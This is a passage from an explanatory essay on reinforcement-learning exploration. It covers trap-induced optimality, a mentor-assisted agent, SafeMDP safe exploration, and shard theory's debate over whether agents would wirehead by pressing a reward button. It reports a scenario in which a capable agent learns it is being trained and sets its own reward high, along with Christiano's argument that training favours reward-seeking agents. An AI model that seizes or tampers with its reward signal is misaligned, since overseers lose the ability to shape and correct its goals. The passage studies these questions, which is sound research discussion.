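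An agent can fall into a trap and still count as optimal, because the definition of optimality compares it only with what is still possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal. Until it is trapped, the agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a large reward.

This proof applies only to agents that have the guarantee, which ordinary agents lack. Cohen and colleagues mention that an ε-greedy agent with an exploration rate of 1/t can miss features of an environment that appear only once every 2^t steps, so the theorem doesn't imply that such an agent will destroy itself. But it does show that in a dangerous world, no agent can be guaranteed both to eventually correct every undeserved penalty and to stay intact.

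An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. A proof shows that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee depends on the mentor both to stay safe and to correct its undervaluation of an action. If the mentor shares its mistaken belief about the action, neither of them tries it.

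### Expanding a safe set

An agent can sometimes test a penalty from a safe distance. *SafeMDP*, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), starts from a set of states that are known to be safe. It measures a safety feature in the states it visits and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar states tend to have similar values, to predict that feature in states it has not visited. It adds a new state to the set only if the state meets three requirements:

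- The predicted safety is above a threshold even after allowing for uncertainty.
- The agent can reach the state.
- From there, the agent can return to the known safe set through states it has also classified as safe.

As a simplified example, suppose a state is safe if its feature is above 0, and the feature changes by at most 0.2 between neighboring states. If the agent measures 0.5 in one state, the feature must be at least 0.3 in the next state and 0.1 in the second, but it could be as low as −0.1 in the third. If the agent then visits the second state and measures 0.4, the feature in the third must be at least 0.2, so that state is safe to visit too. An agent that had wrongly marked the third state as dangerous could therefore correct the mistake without entering any state that might be unsafe.

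The method guarantees that the agent finds every state that can be certified as safe from the starting set, up to a tolerance ε, without entering an unsafe one. This holds only if the starting set is safe, the model is right about how quickly safety changes, and the agent knows where its moves lead, since it has to plan a way back. If unsafe states surround a good one, the agent never visits it, because it would have to pass through an unsafe state to get there, and so it keeps any low estimate it has of the reward there.

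These methods protect an agent while it explores, but they don't by themselves prevent the failure described earlier, in which a network forgets a catastrophe it had learned to avoid.

### Rewards the agent never samples

The reasons given so far for avoiding an action are that it might bring too little reward or end the agent's ability to earn any. Shard theory, a research program that Alex Turner and Quintin Pope started, suggests that an agent could also have reason to avoid an action that would bring a lot of reward. On this view, reinforcement builds motivations, called shards, from the behavior an agent actually tries. Each shard becomes active in situations similar to those where earlier behavior led to reward. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin would come to want trash in bins, and not necessarily the reward.

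The usual example is wireheading, in which an agent takes direct control of its own reward, for instance by pressing its trainer's reward button.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, and concludes that "real-world general RL agents won't explore like that because that would be stupid". If an agent never presses a button that gives reward, that reward can't reinforce anything, and the agent keeps its existing motivations. Turner adds that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little" to such agents.

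The policy-gradient update supports part of this, since its expected effect on an action shrinks with the action's probability. But under softmax that probability never reaches zero, so the theorem in *Small steps no more* applies in a bandit. The agent would eventually press the button, though perhaps not within any realistic training run. Churn in a neural network could make this happen sooner.

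To prevent an agent from pressing the button by accident early in training, Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He expects that an agent that cares about trash will then see that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and will decline to press it. Such an agent may estimate the button's reward accurately and still have almost no propensity to press it.

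An agent may come to avoid an action even after trying it and being rewarded. In an example from discussions of shard theory, a man who cares about mathematics and studies it every evening takes ketamine before studying one night. He enjoys himself, which reinforces taking the drug, but he gets no useful work done. He also learns that the drug ruins his studying, and his established motivation to study can outweigh the new, weak habit. If the pleasant evening adds 0.5 to the softmax preference for the drug and the new knowledge subtracts 3, the probability of taking the drug falls from 50% to about 8%.

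This requires an agent that can predict consequences and whose existing motivations respond to those predictions. The gradient bandit lacks both the predictions and the motivations. The example came with a proposed experiment in which an agent trained to jump high finds potions that weaken its jumps but multiply its reward. The hypothesis is that the agent would avoid the potions after trying them, but repeated tries might strengthen the habit of drinking them faster than the agent learns what they do.

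Enough exploration would remove the protection. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how a strong exploration bonus could lead a highly capable agent to wirehead. The agent learns that it is being trained and that its reward is stored somewhere, becomes curious about setting the reward to a high value, and is able to do so. Its curiosity also has to keep it from considering that this would change its goals. The scenario requires eight conditions to hold at once, and its author considers it plausible but not certain. A commenter replied that the defense only has to show that training is very unlikely to find wireheading before the agent can foresee the consequences, not that it could never find it.

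In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised an objection that applies even if the agent never finds the button. If rewards differ even slightly from the intended task during ordinary training, an agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will do better than one that tries to complete the task, so training will favor it. In his view, incomplete exploration protects the original goal only if reward and task match perfectly, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes answered that reward and task may match closely in the agent's early experience, and that an agent that comes to care about the task then could later avoid situations where they differ.

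Both sides of this exchange rely on argument rather than experiments. Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a counterclaim that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* says it is hard to draw testable predictions from the definition of a shard. Most of the examples involve people and addictive drugs, and they are applied to trained agents by analogy.
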